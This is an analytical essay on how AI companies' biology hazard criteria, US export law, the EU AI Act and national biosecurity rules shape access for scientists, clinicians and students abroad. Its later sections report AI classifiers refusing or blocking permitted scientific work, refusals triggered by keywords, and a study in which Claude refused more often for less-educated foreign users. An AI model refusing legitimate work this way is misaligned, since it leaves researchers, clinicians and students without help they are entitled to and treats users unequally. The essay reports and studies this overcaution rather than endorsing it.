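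On 30 June, for example, Anthropic promised to give designated officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It also promised to let them test new safeguards independently. These commitments give officials no formal veto, and Anthropic describes the industry standard it hopes to develop with them as voluntary. But the government had just kept two of Anthropic's products off the market for more than two weeks, so the company has a strong reason to take officials' advice.

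Other companies have similar relationships with the government. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Tech Jacks Solutions, citing CNBC, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models for biological, chemical and cyber risks before release.

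There are good reasons to involve a government. It has intelligence about weapons programmes that no company can collect, and a company might not risk giving anyone access to its strongest biology model without official support. Outsiders also have few ways to check a company's judgment. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of that model to assess other dangers, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. Government testers could provide such an assessment, but confidential testing would not give scientists abroad evidence they could examine.

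### When an answer counts as an export

Export law also gives companies a reason to restrict biology even without a government order. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that US export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department controls "technology", which includes unpublished information about how to produce certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The State Department controls technical data about biological agents designed or modified for military use.

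Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If an American engineer in San Francisco shows a British colleague a model's unpublished instructions for producing a controlled toxin, this counts as an export to Britain. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that it could also count as an export when a publicly available model gives controlled information to a foreign user, and that the developer or the company deploying the model could be responsible.

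Neither department controls information that is already public, and most of what a student or clinician would ask about is public. But a model trained only on public documents can combine them into something that none of them contains, and this might count as new, controlled information. A company cannot have a lawyer examine each answer and usually does not know the user's nationality. The safest course is to block the whole subject for everyone, much as Anthropic had to do with its models in June.

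It is uncertain how much export law explains the restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues present liability for a model's answers as a possibility, and Anthropic cites the danger of misuse as the reason for its biology block. Export law also could not explain the refusal to summarize published research on saponin, unless the summary revealed controlled information that the papers did not.

The law has a clearer effect on who can help to write the criteria. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreigners, and a company may need a licence before showing them what a model can do. Getting one can take a month or more. Companies often want to finish testing within weeks, so they may be tempted to use only US citizens. The Commerce Department requires no licence for much of this information when the expert comes from a member of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate controls on chemical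 and biological exports. Neither Taiwan nor any African country belongs to it. An expert on Lassa fever from Nigeria, where the disease is endemic, is therefore harder to consult than one from Belgium. The State Department's rules are stricter and require authorization for almost any foreigner.

The June order went beyond these rules on knowledge, because it restricted access to the models whatever the user asked. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls it an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, a similar order in future would cut off foreigners but not Americans, which would remove one source of pressure to lift it.

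### What the European Union requires

The European Union also has power over these companies. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks if they offer those models in the EU. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

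The Code lists four risks that signatories must always consider. One is that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including by making such weapons much easier for malicious actors to develop or obtain. Each company must define levels of risk, explain which it considers acceptable, and report its assessment and safeguards to the Commission's AI Office. The Code's examples of safeguards include much the same methods that already restrict biologists: filtering training data, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users.

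The Code does not list the biology questions that a model may answer, so the companies still write their own hazard criteria, but it requires them to justify those criteria to an outside body. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. These powers and requirements push companies towards caution. The Code offers little help to a European virologist who finds a classifier too strict, and it would not have obliged Anthropic to keep Fable 5 available in Europe in June.

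### Whether the companies choose

US companies choose the hazard criteria that most users encounter. No public order required Anthropic to block biology in Fable 5 or to loosen the block later. The US government has a larger role in verified access to the strongest biology models, having helped to design Anthropic's programme. The Commerce Department can also overrule the company on whether foreigners can use a model at all.

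In response to the June order, Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This resembles the critics' complaint about Anthropic, since they demand the same kind of justification for users abroad in step 5 of the objection.

A government that forbids a company to serve foreigners is exercising public power over them. Government involvement therefore also weakens the sceptic's reply that a firm which declines to provide a service is not governing anybody, though that reply may hold for a rule the company sets itself. The virologist in Taiwan cannot vote for the US government and, unlike a colleague in France, has no regulator in Brussels to which the companies must explain themselves.

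## How national biosecurity rules differ, and earlier disputes over them

Nearly all governments have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons. But they disagree on which pathogens to control, on whether to control organisms, experiments or knowledge, and on who should give permission. A US company therefore has no common standard to adopt, which gives users abroad more reason to object to its restrictions.

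### What the United States controls

The strictest US rules apply to materials. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* covers about 60 organisms and toxins, including the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax and the viruses that cause Ebola and Lassa fever. Anyone who wants to keep one must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, and the FBI checks the staff. *HHS select agents and toxins*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, extends the controls to genetic material that can produce an infectious copy of a listed virus, and to toxins above a set amount, such as one milligram of botulinum toxin. These rules don't restrict information, so anyone can buy a textbook that describes plague bacteria.

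The US government controls experiments separately, mainly through research grants. Its first policy on dual-use research, from 2012, applied to 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment, and a 2024 revision covered many more agents. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for some risky research and called for new rules. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) contains those rules. It replaces the 2024 policy and judges research by its likely outcome, regardless of the organism.

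The 2026 policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as research that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible or more harmful, changing which hosts it can infect, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. If such an outcome is merely possible, an independent body must first review the project. American scientists disagree about the right standard, and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease specialists fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

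Pannu and colleagues had already recommended a similar change for AI. They accept that lists of pathogens are useful for controlling access to organisms, but want evaluators of AI models to assess what a model enables someone to do. Lists are easy to follow, but they miss dangers that come from recombining parts of unlisted organisms and can also restrict too much. A classifier that blocks a question because it mentions plague is applying something like the select agents list to information, which US law does not do.

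The question that OpenAI's service reportedly blocked for the virologist in Taiwan probably falls outside both US systems. The only enterovirus on the select agents list causes a disease of pigs, and measuring the acidity of infected cells does not make a virus more dangerous. A federally funded laboratory in California could presumably run the experiment under ordinary biosafety rules. In this case, the company's restriction seems to have gone further than US law.

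The 2026 policy also does not restrict most purely computational research, including the development of biological models, unless it involves a foreign institution, country or person that the government has designated "of concern". Its provisions on publication are mostly advisory. Journals "should consider" extra review of risky papers, but institutions that receive federal money must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security.

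Outside the United States, the policy applies to any laboratory that takes American research money. Federal agencies may not fund work in countries of concern, and elsewhere they must check that the institution meets US oversight standards. A Nigerian group with a US grant, like a Nigerian user of Claude, has to follow rules that Nigerians had no part in writing. But the group knows which agency made the decision, and the rules are public.

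### How other countries divide the task

The European Union has no counterpart to the select agents list. Its directive on biological agents at work requires employers to notify a national authority before they first use any pathogen outside the most harmless group. Another directive requires the authority's consent for higher-risk work with genetically modified microorganisms. These laws protect workers and the environment, but protection against theft and misuse is largely up to each member state. Denmark, for example, licenses the possession of listed agents. Under the EU's 2021 export regulation, a company needs a licence from its national government to send a listed pathogen, or technical information for producing one, out of the Union. Published information and basic scientific research are exempt.

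In Britain, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires a laboratory to notify the Home Office before it keeps any agent listed in the Act's Schedule 5. The laboratory does not need a licence under this Act, but the government can order it to improve its security, exclude a member of staff or destroy the material. Schedule 5 includes dengue virus, which the US list omits, and three species of *Brucella* (bacteria that infect livestock and people), which the United States removed from its list in January 2025.

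Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, Britain also requires postgraduates from most countries to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they study certain sensitive subjects, some of them in biology. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and a few other countries are exempt. The scheme, which a democratic government runs openly, is a closer precedent for nationality-based limits on knowledge than any pathogen list.

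China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, covers epidemics, laboratories, biotechnology and human genetic data. Only organizations legally established in China may carry out high-risk or medium-risk biotechnology research, and they must obtain approval for it or register it. Health or agricultural authorities must approve experiments with highly pathogenic organisms. Only government bodies may release major biosecurity information, and foreign organizations may not collect Chinese human genetic material or send it abroad. Some of these provisions treat biological data as a national resource as well as a hazard.

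India addresses the same two concerns through different laws. Rules from 1989 set up a hierarchy of committees, from individual institutions to national bodies, that must approve work with hazardous microorganisms and genetically engineered organisms. A 2005 law on weapons of mass destruction controls transfers of sensitive materials and technology, which the trade ministry licenses. India's Biological Diversity Act of 2002 requires approval from the National Biodiversity Authority to transfer research results about Indian organisms, including microbes, to foreigners, but exempts ordinary publication in journals. The Act is meant to keep foreign companies from profiting without sharing the gains, so an Indian official may restrict information that an American official would consider harmless.

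Nigeria's National Biosafety Management Agency issues permits for work with genetically modified organisms. A 2019 amendment to its founding law extended the agency's remit to biosecurity and to newer methods such as synthetic biology. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's public health agency, has written a legal framework for biosafety and biosecurity that member states can adapt. Unlike the American approach, this regional one lets each state decide how to turn the framework into law.

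| Place | Materials | Experiments | Publication or information | Who gives permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Registration for listed agents | Funding rules based on outcomes | Export law and conditions on grants | CDC or Agriculture Department; funding agencies; Commerce and State Departments |
| European Union | Workplace notification and export licences | Consent for higher-risk genetic modification | Export licences for unpublished technology | National authorities in each member state |
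| United Kingdom | Notification for listed agents | Consent for higher-risk genetic modification | Export licences and certificates for foreign postgraduates | Health and Safety Executive for experiments; trade department for exports; Foreign Office for students |
| China | Controls by class of pathogen | Approval or registration by level of risk | Official release of major biosecurity information; export licences | Health, agriculture, science and commerce authorities |
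| India | Approval for hazardous microorganisms | Approval for genetic engineering | Controls on technology exports and on some research results passed to foreigners | Biosafety committees; trade ministry; National Biodiversity Authority |
| Nigeria | Permits for modified organisms | Permits for modification | Not a main subject of the biosafety law | National Biosafety Management Agency |

When these governments restrict information on safety grounds, they mostly restrict unpublished technology that crosses a border, whereas AI hazard criteria also cover published science. A company could reply that a model provides assistance as well as information, and European law makes a similar distinction. The 2021 regulation can require a licence for technical assistance, but only when it is linked to weapons, and it exempts assistance that only passes on public information.

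### How few countries oversee dual-use research

Most governments have no policy on dual-use research for a company to follow. Fewer than 5% of the 195 countries covered by the 2019 Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which rates preparedness for epidemics, provided oversight of such research. In the 2021 edition, countries averaged 2.6 out of 100 for dual-use research and a culture of responsible science, according to the GHS Index's *Global preparedness*. They averaged 63.3 for immunization, so weak health systems alone do not explain the low score.

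These figures are old. Researchers collected the data for the 2021 edition of the Index between August 2020 and June 2021, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2021), a US organization that helped create the Index. China's Biosecurity Law took effect during those months, and the United States has since replaced its own policy. African countries have newer scores, from 2026, but the worldwide figures are still from 2021.

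GAO, the US Congress's audit office, compared other governments' rules by looking for components comparable to ten from the US system. It did not evaluate whether those governments enforced their rules. Such a comparison could therefore make a country with an elaborate but unenforced policy look better than one that prevents dangerous experiments by licensing every laboratory.

Most countries have no rules on dual-use research, which weakens the simple version of the critics' case, that Anthropic should defer to each user's national rules. The lack of oversight may also justify more caution. Global BioLabs (2023), a survey of high-containment laboratories, warned that countries were building many more of them, including in places with weak oversight. But a country without a dual-use policy may still have competent laboratories, and the people in them have usually not broken any rule. Restricting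 them because their government failed to regulate would hold them responsible for something they cannot fix.

### The same pathogen in different places

The United States has about seven human cases of plague in a typical year. Madagascar has outbreaks almost every year, including one in 2017 with more than 2,400 confirmed, probable and suspected cases. An unregistered US diagnostic laboratory that finds plague bacteria in a patient's sample must normally report them and then destroy or transfer them within seven days. This is a small burden for an American hospital that sees plague once in a decade. A similar rule in Madagascar would hinder routine public health work unless every relevant laboratory could afford to register, because laboratories there need to keep bacteria from many patients to find out whether plague is becoming resistant to antibiotics.

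Lassa virus raises a similar difficulty. Nigeria has cases every year, and the virus varies so much between regions that a test designed for one strain can miss another, so Nigerian laboratories need to collect and sequence local samples. In the United States, where only an occasional traveller brings the virus in, few laboratories have a medical reason to keep it, so an unusual request for it deserves more suspicion. Kyasanur Forest disease is an even clearer case, because the virus circulates in southwestern India but is on the American list.

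Some agents under US controls also occur naturally in the United States. Rodents in the western states carry plague, and anthrax still kills cattle there, as it does in parts of Africa and Central Asia. The Code of Federal Regulations allows for this by exempting an agent in its natural environment until someone collects or cultivates it. It also lets people apply to exclude weakened strains, and the usual livestock vaccine strain of anthrax has been excluded this way. Similar exemptions could make a common list workable in more countries, if people there could apply for them.

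The United States has changed its own list of regulated agents because of local needs. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Agriculture Department, explained in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) why it was removing three species of *Brucella*. Since 2018 the law has required the department to consider whether listing an agent would harm research on the disease it causes, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent unlisted. Of the 69 comments APHIS received on its wider proposal, 44 supported removing all three species, and another 11 supported removing *Brucella abortus*. Many commenters said the controls were holding back vaccines for wildlife, and APHIS agreed that the controls burdened research.

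APHIS relied heavily on conditions in the United States, including modern cattle farming, effective quarantine and an effective vaccine. One opponent described an incident abroad in which more than 300 veterinary workers were exposed to *B. abortus* while vaccinating cattle, with several deaths. APHIS replied that antibiotics are widely available in the United States and that deaths there are rare. That reasoning suits an American list, but a country with scarce antibiotics and poor quarantine might conclude from the same facts either that it needs the research more or that it can tolerate the risk less.

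Criteria based on outcomes would transfer between countries better than lists of pathogens. Making plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics would be dangerous in both Antananarivo and Atlanta, but growing them from a patient's sample is routine medical work in Antananarivo and unusual in Atlanta. Differences in where a disease is endemic are therefore a reason for countries to have different rules on handling and diagnosis, but little reason for them to have different rules on making a pathogen more transmissible.

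### The treaty and the suppliers' club

Both sides of this dispute can cite the Biological Weapons Convention. Article III forbids members to transfer biological weapons, or the means to make them, to anyone, or to help any state or group acquire them. Article X obliges members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. Under the same article, members should avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development.

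The two obligations conflict because the same equipment can have peaceful and military uses. A country needs a large fermenter to produce some vaccines, but could also use it to grow bacteria for a weapon. The Convention has no inspectors who could tell an exporter which use a buyer intends. Negotiators worked for years on a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and accept visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

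The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among supplier states, began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons it had made partly with materials from Western companies. The Group extended its controls to biology in the early 1990s. Participants agree on common lists and require export licences for the items on them. Decisions are made by consensus among participants, so other countries have no vote on the lists, even when their laboratories need the goods.

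The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, has long objected to the Australia Group's export controls. Its members argue that a treaty open to all should govern biological trade, that a self-selected group has no authority to restrict it, and that the restrictions breach Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. Australia Group participants answer that Article III of the convention obliges them to control exports, that a licence requirement is not a ban, and that they refuse few applications. The number of refusals can understate the effect of the controls, because a laboratory that expects delay or refusal may never place an order.

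This is the closest precedent here to the six-step objection, because the suppliers write the rules. One possible remedy is to join the suppliers' group. India did so in 2018, when it joined the Australia Group despite being a founding member of the Non-Aligned Movement, and it gained a voice in the group's decisions. No comparable membership would give a country a say in a company's hazard criteria. In 2022 the Convention's members also agreed to develop a mechanism for cooperation under Article X, so the complaint is at least on an official agenda.

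### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two research groups, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health, found ways to make the H5N1 bird flu virus pass through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, and flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier led one group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin.

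In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers' conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no legal power over either journal or over a Dutch laboratory. But the US government accepted its advice, and the journals and scientists held back the papers while the dispute continued.

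The board wanted officials to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them. The WHO held a meeting on the papers in Geneva in February 2012. Its 22 participants included the two lead scientists and representatives of the journals, the funders and the countries that had supplied the viruses. Most concluded that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full, partly because nobody had a practical way to decide who should receive the missing details. The participants were mostly flu specialists, so they may have favoured publication more than a broader group would have.

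In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and new information about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The Dutch government had by then separately told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to *Science* would be an export of controlled technology under European law. He applied for a licence under protest and received it in April. Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the paper was basic scientific research and therefore exempt. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving open whether the paper was exempt.

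The affair supports the critics on one point. An American board applied a cautious standard to foreign science and changed its mind after others presented their evidence. If it had decided privately and heard from nobody abroad, its first recommendation might well have stood. Governments also could not set up a system in 2012 for deciding who should get the details. AI companies now run a version of that system themselves, through verified access schemes.

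The Dutch state asserted a stronger legal power over the manuscript than the United States did, so the affair does not show that other governments preferred openness. Nor does it show that openness was the right policy. The US position has since become stricter. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, interprets the 2026 policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If such experiments cannot get funding, disputes over publishing their results will not arise.

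### Indonesia's virus samples

Fouchier's experiments had started with a virus from Indonesia, a country already at the centre of another dispute. Under a long-standing WHO system, countries sent flu samples to a network of laboratories, which passed suitable strains to vaccine companies. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending its H5N1 samples. It had recorded more human deaths from the virus than any other country, and had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that Indonesia was giving away its viruses but would be unable to afford the vaccines made from them, or to get any in a pandemic.

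Her critics answered that withholding samples endangered everyone, because scientists need recent viruses to detect dangerous changes and update vaccines. They were right about the immediate risk, but the old system also depended on Indonesians accepting the risk that, in a pandemic, rich countries could have taken most of the vaccine through advance contracts.

Indonesia had bargaining power because other countries needed its flu virus samples. After four years of negotiations, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under the framework, countries share flu viruses through a WHO-coordinated network, and manufacturers that receive them sign contracts with the WHO. A vaccine company can, for example, commit to donating part of its production in a pandemic and reserving another part at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also contribute to its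 costs.

Negotiators have yet to agree on a similar system for other pathogens. Countries adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing for later. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the disagreement. Richer countries want scientists everywhere to have quick and easy access to new pathogen data, as they had in January 2020, when Chinese scientists posted the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. Many poorer countries want guarantees that they will get the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. Some propose a database open only to users who register and sign contracts with the WHO.

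Even the scope of the system is unsettled. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, whether to draw up a list and whether to leave out influenza. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests in the talks. The negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. They now aim to finish for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Countries cannot begin to consider ratifying the agreement until they have adopted the PABS annex (Hindustan Times, *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*, 2026).

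In the pathogen talks, rich countries are asking for open access, and some poor countries are asking for registration and contracts. Critics of the AI companies object to registration and contracts, but they need not be inconsistent. Countries in both disputes want a share of control over something that affects them, and whether that means more openness depends on who holds it now. Developing countries have not settled on demanding unrestricted access to biological information.

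### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The parties to each of these disputes were identifiable and could answer one another. Supari spoke for Indonesia, the US board recorded its votes, and Fouchier could challenge his own government in court. The select agents rules also let applicants appeal to an official, whereas the virologist in Taiwan had no comparable official to write to. Someone who wants the government to exclude a weakened strain from those rules can submit evidence, receives a written decision, and can ask the Secretary of Health and Human Services to reconsider a refusal and give reasons.

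States were also the main parties in the treaty and virus-sharing disputes, and they had a forum for raising them. No international body is responsible for hearing a country's complaint about an AI company's hazard criteria. The EU's Code of Practice gives European regulators some oversight, but Nigeria and India have no part in it. The WHO would be an imperfect substitute because Taiwan is not a member and the United States, where the companies are based, left in January 2026.

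Chatbot users have no obvious equivalent to Indonesia's bargaining power, but governments may have some. The Belfer Center notes that AI models for biology rely on large databases of pathogen sequences, to which laboratories around the world contribute. A government could ask for access to models trained on such data, just as Indonesia asked for access to vaccines. It would have less bargaining power than Indonesia had, because much of the data is already public and a company can copy it without asking for another sample.

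The number of decisions differs too. The US board could spend months on two manuscripts and read both in full, whereas a classifier makes a decision on every request. No panel could review every decision, so a forum would have to examine the written hazard criteria and samples of the classifier's mistakes, which would require records that only the companies hold.

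## What low-resource laboratories, clinics and classrooms lose

Step 4 of the objection claims that hazard criteria burden some countries more than others. Only the companies have records of which requests their classifiers block and where the users are, so outsiders have to rely on complaints, trials of AI in clinics, and tests of how models treat different users. The complaints describe blocked work but don't show how much is blocked. The trials carefully measure the effects of AI support in a clinic, but not what happens when a company restricts it.

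### Researchers

A biomedical researcher who seems to work in Brazil started the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, where the virologist in Taiwan later complained. In August 2026 the researcher left Codex running overnight on a research task before a deadline. Codex stopped and displayed a notice that it could not show the content and that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access. The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same notice.

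One researcher argues that scientists in Brazil and elsewhere already have unequal access to computing, specialized software, reagents and institutional support. AI could make up for some of these gaps, but the restrictions add another barrier. A virologist describes an example from Taiwan, where a university has no budget for OpenAI accounts. Its scientists buy personal accounts, which do not let them apply for verified access.

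This problem also occurs in the United States. One participant says that paying for a personal account is the most common arrangement in the life sciences. The US doctoral student who made the same complaint has a personal account that a department pays for, and works in a laboratory where some people have business subscriptions and others have individual ones. The rule therefore treats colleagues in the same laboratory differently, as well as researchers in different countries.

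The student proposes that OpenAI verify individuals every year through a background check, proof that they work in biology, a publication search and a questionnaire. The student says the background check would be easy for US citizens and apologizes to colleagues abroad. So even a reform meant to admit individuals could favour Americans. The virologist suggests checking an institutional website, identity card or email address instead. That would work in most countries, but such evidence is easier to fake and shows less about a person's intentions.

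Participants in the thread say OpenAI's safeguards have interrupted laboratory protocols, diabetes research and even the proofreading of a finished manuscript. Except for the virologist's question about acidity, they do not include their requests, so readers cannot judge whether the classifier was wrong. People whose questions went through had no reason to post. The posts are good evidence that the account rules leave some working scientists without a way to apply, but they cannot show how often this happens or whether it happens more in Brazil than in Ohio.

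The virologist believes the filter simply reacts to words such as "virus" and "replication". *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) provides some support for this. It tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on the benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues, and found that refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on the biology. Suspicious keywords in a routine task could trigger a refusal, while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file could pass unnoticed.

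A filter's design also heavily affects how many harmless requests it blocks. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports that a filter specialized in biology blocked three of 300 harmless prompts about proteins (1.0%), while Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter, blocked 34 (11.3%). A researcher could therefore lose far more answers because a company chose a cruder filter, even if its written criteria were the same.

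Most of these researchers have substitutes. The diabetes researcher was planning to return to Claude, and the American student's laboratory already uses Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for different jobs. But a second subscription is harder to afford for someone who pays out of their own salary, and another company's classifier may block the same question.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has started to address the cost. Its *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offers approved faculty and postdoctoral researchers in supported countries three free Plus seats for up to a year, with applications opening on 23 November 2026. Applicants must have published in the past three years, and biology is among the eligible fields. Neither this offer nor Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), which limits free seats to 25 per laboratory, mentions looser biology safeguards. The virologist in Taiwan might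 therefore get a free account that still blocks the question about acidity.

### Clinicians

The best evidence of what AI can do for clinicians in poorer countries comes from Kenya. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, provide much of the primary care there, often with no senior colleague to consult. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

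Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, developed AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician can ignore, and red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given an AI decision support tool to half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that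 the physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of the visits without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half.

The raters judged written records, however, and two raters of the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote it. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

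Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later tested whether patients did better with the tool, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After the team adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the range of uncertainty ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. So the trial did not show that AI helped patients, although reviewers of 2,000 records again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

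Treatment failure was rare, so a real improvement would have been hard to detect. Trial co-author Bilal Mateen says in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. The model cost four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth paying for.

AI advice can also do harm. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when an earlier version of the tool gave advice only if clinicians asked for it. In 7.8% of visits the advice included something potentially harmful, and in 8.0% it helped reduce a risk in the clinician's original notes. In one error, the model treated an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Follow-up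 found no patients harmed by the advice. A clinic that lost such a tool would therefore lose some harmful advice along with the good.

None of these studies tested a biosecurity restriction, so they cannot measure the harm that restrictions cause. At most, they indicate what a clinic might lose if it could not use AI at all. A classifier would block only some requests, probably very few in ordinary primary care. About 60% of patients in the 2026 trial had a fever or an infection, but presumably few had a disease caused by a pathogen covered by hazard criteria.

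The exceptions could be serious. A clinical officer who suspects Lassa fever or is treating a farm worker for pesticide poisoning may have little experience with either condition and need an answer quickly. Fable 5 still restricts virology and toxicology, so before relying on it, a hospital should test whether the model's classifier allows these clinical questions.

Clinics also have substitutes. In 2019, Penda introduced a simpler system that used fixed decision trees to remind clinicians how to handle some common conditions. Within a year, alongside other improvements, Penda's adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) reports that community health workers in Rwanda already have an app with a closed decision tree. Such an app cannot refuse a question on biosecurity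 grounds, but it covers only the questions its designers anticipated. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 Rwandan community health workers, which gives some idea of how much the app would have to cover.

Penda designed AI Consult so that it could replace GPT-4o with another model, which would help if OpenAI's safeguards became a problem. A clinic could also use a downloadable model. *Aletheia* (2026) describes one for health workers in Uganda that runs offline on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, but its developers tested it on only ten cases.

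Some clinicians abroad lack access to AI tools for reasons unrelated to biosecurity. Since April 2026, OpenAI has offered a free clinician version of ChatGPT to verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026), OpenAI plans to pilot it in other countries, subject to local regulations, but has set no date. That delay may affect a clinical officer in Nairobi more than any biology classifier does.

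### Students

Students mostly ask about established knowledge, which there is the least reason to restrict on hazard grounds. That made the refusals to explain school biology in July 2026 particularly hard to defend, but Anthropic loosened Fable 5's classifier for biology teaching the following month. Most models also answered the large majority of the 144 harmless prompts in *BioTIER*, which is somewhat reassuring because these include basic or widely known information about risky topics that a microbiology student might need. But experts with doctorates wrote all the prompts, and a first-year student writing in a second language might phrase the same question in a way that looks more suspicious.

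In an older paper, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether models treat people differently because of who they are. They gave GPT-4, an early Claude Opus and Llama 3 the same multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions. Before each question they inserted a short biography of the supposed user, varying the user's education, command of English and country.

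Claude refused almost 11% of questions when the user's biography described a foreigner with little education who was not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude refused some questions on anatomy and women's health that it answered for other users. Nationality alone had less effect. Among highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were about equally accurate for Americans, Iranians and Chinese, while Claude was less accurate for Iranians.

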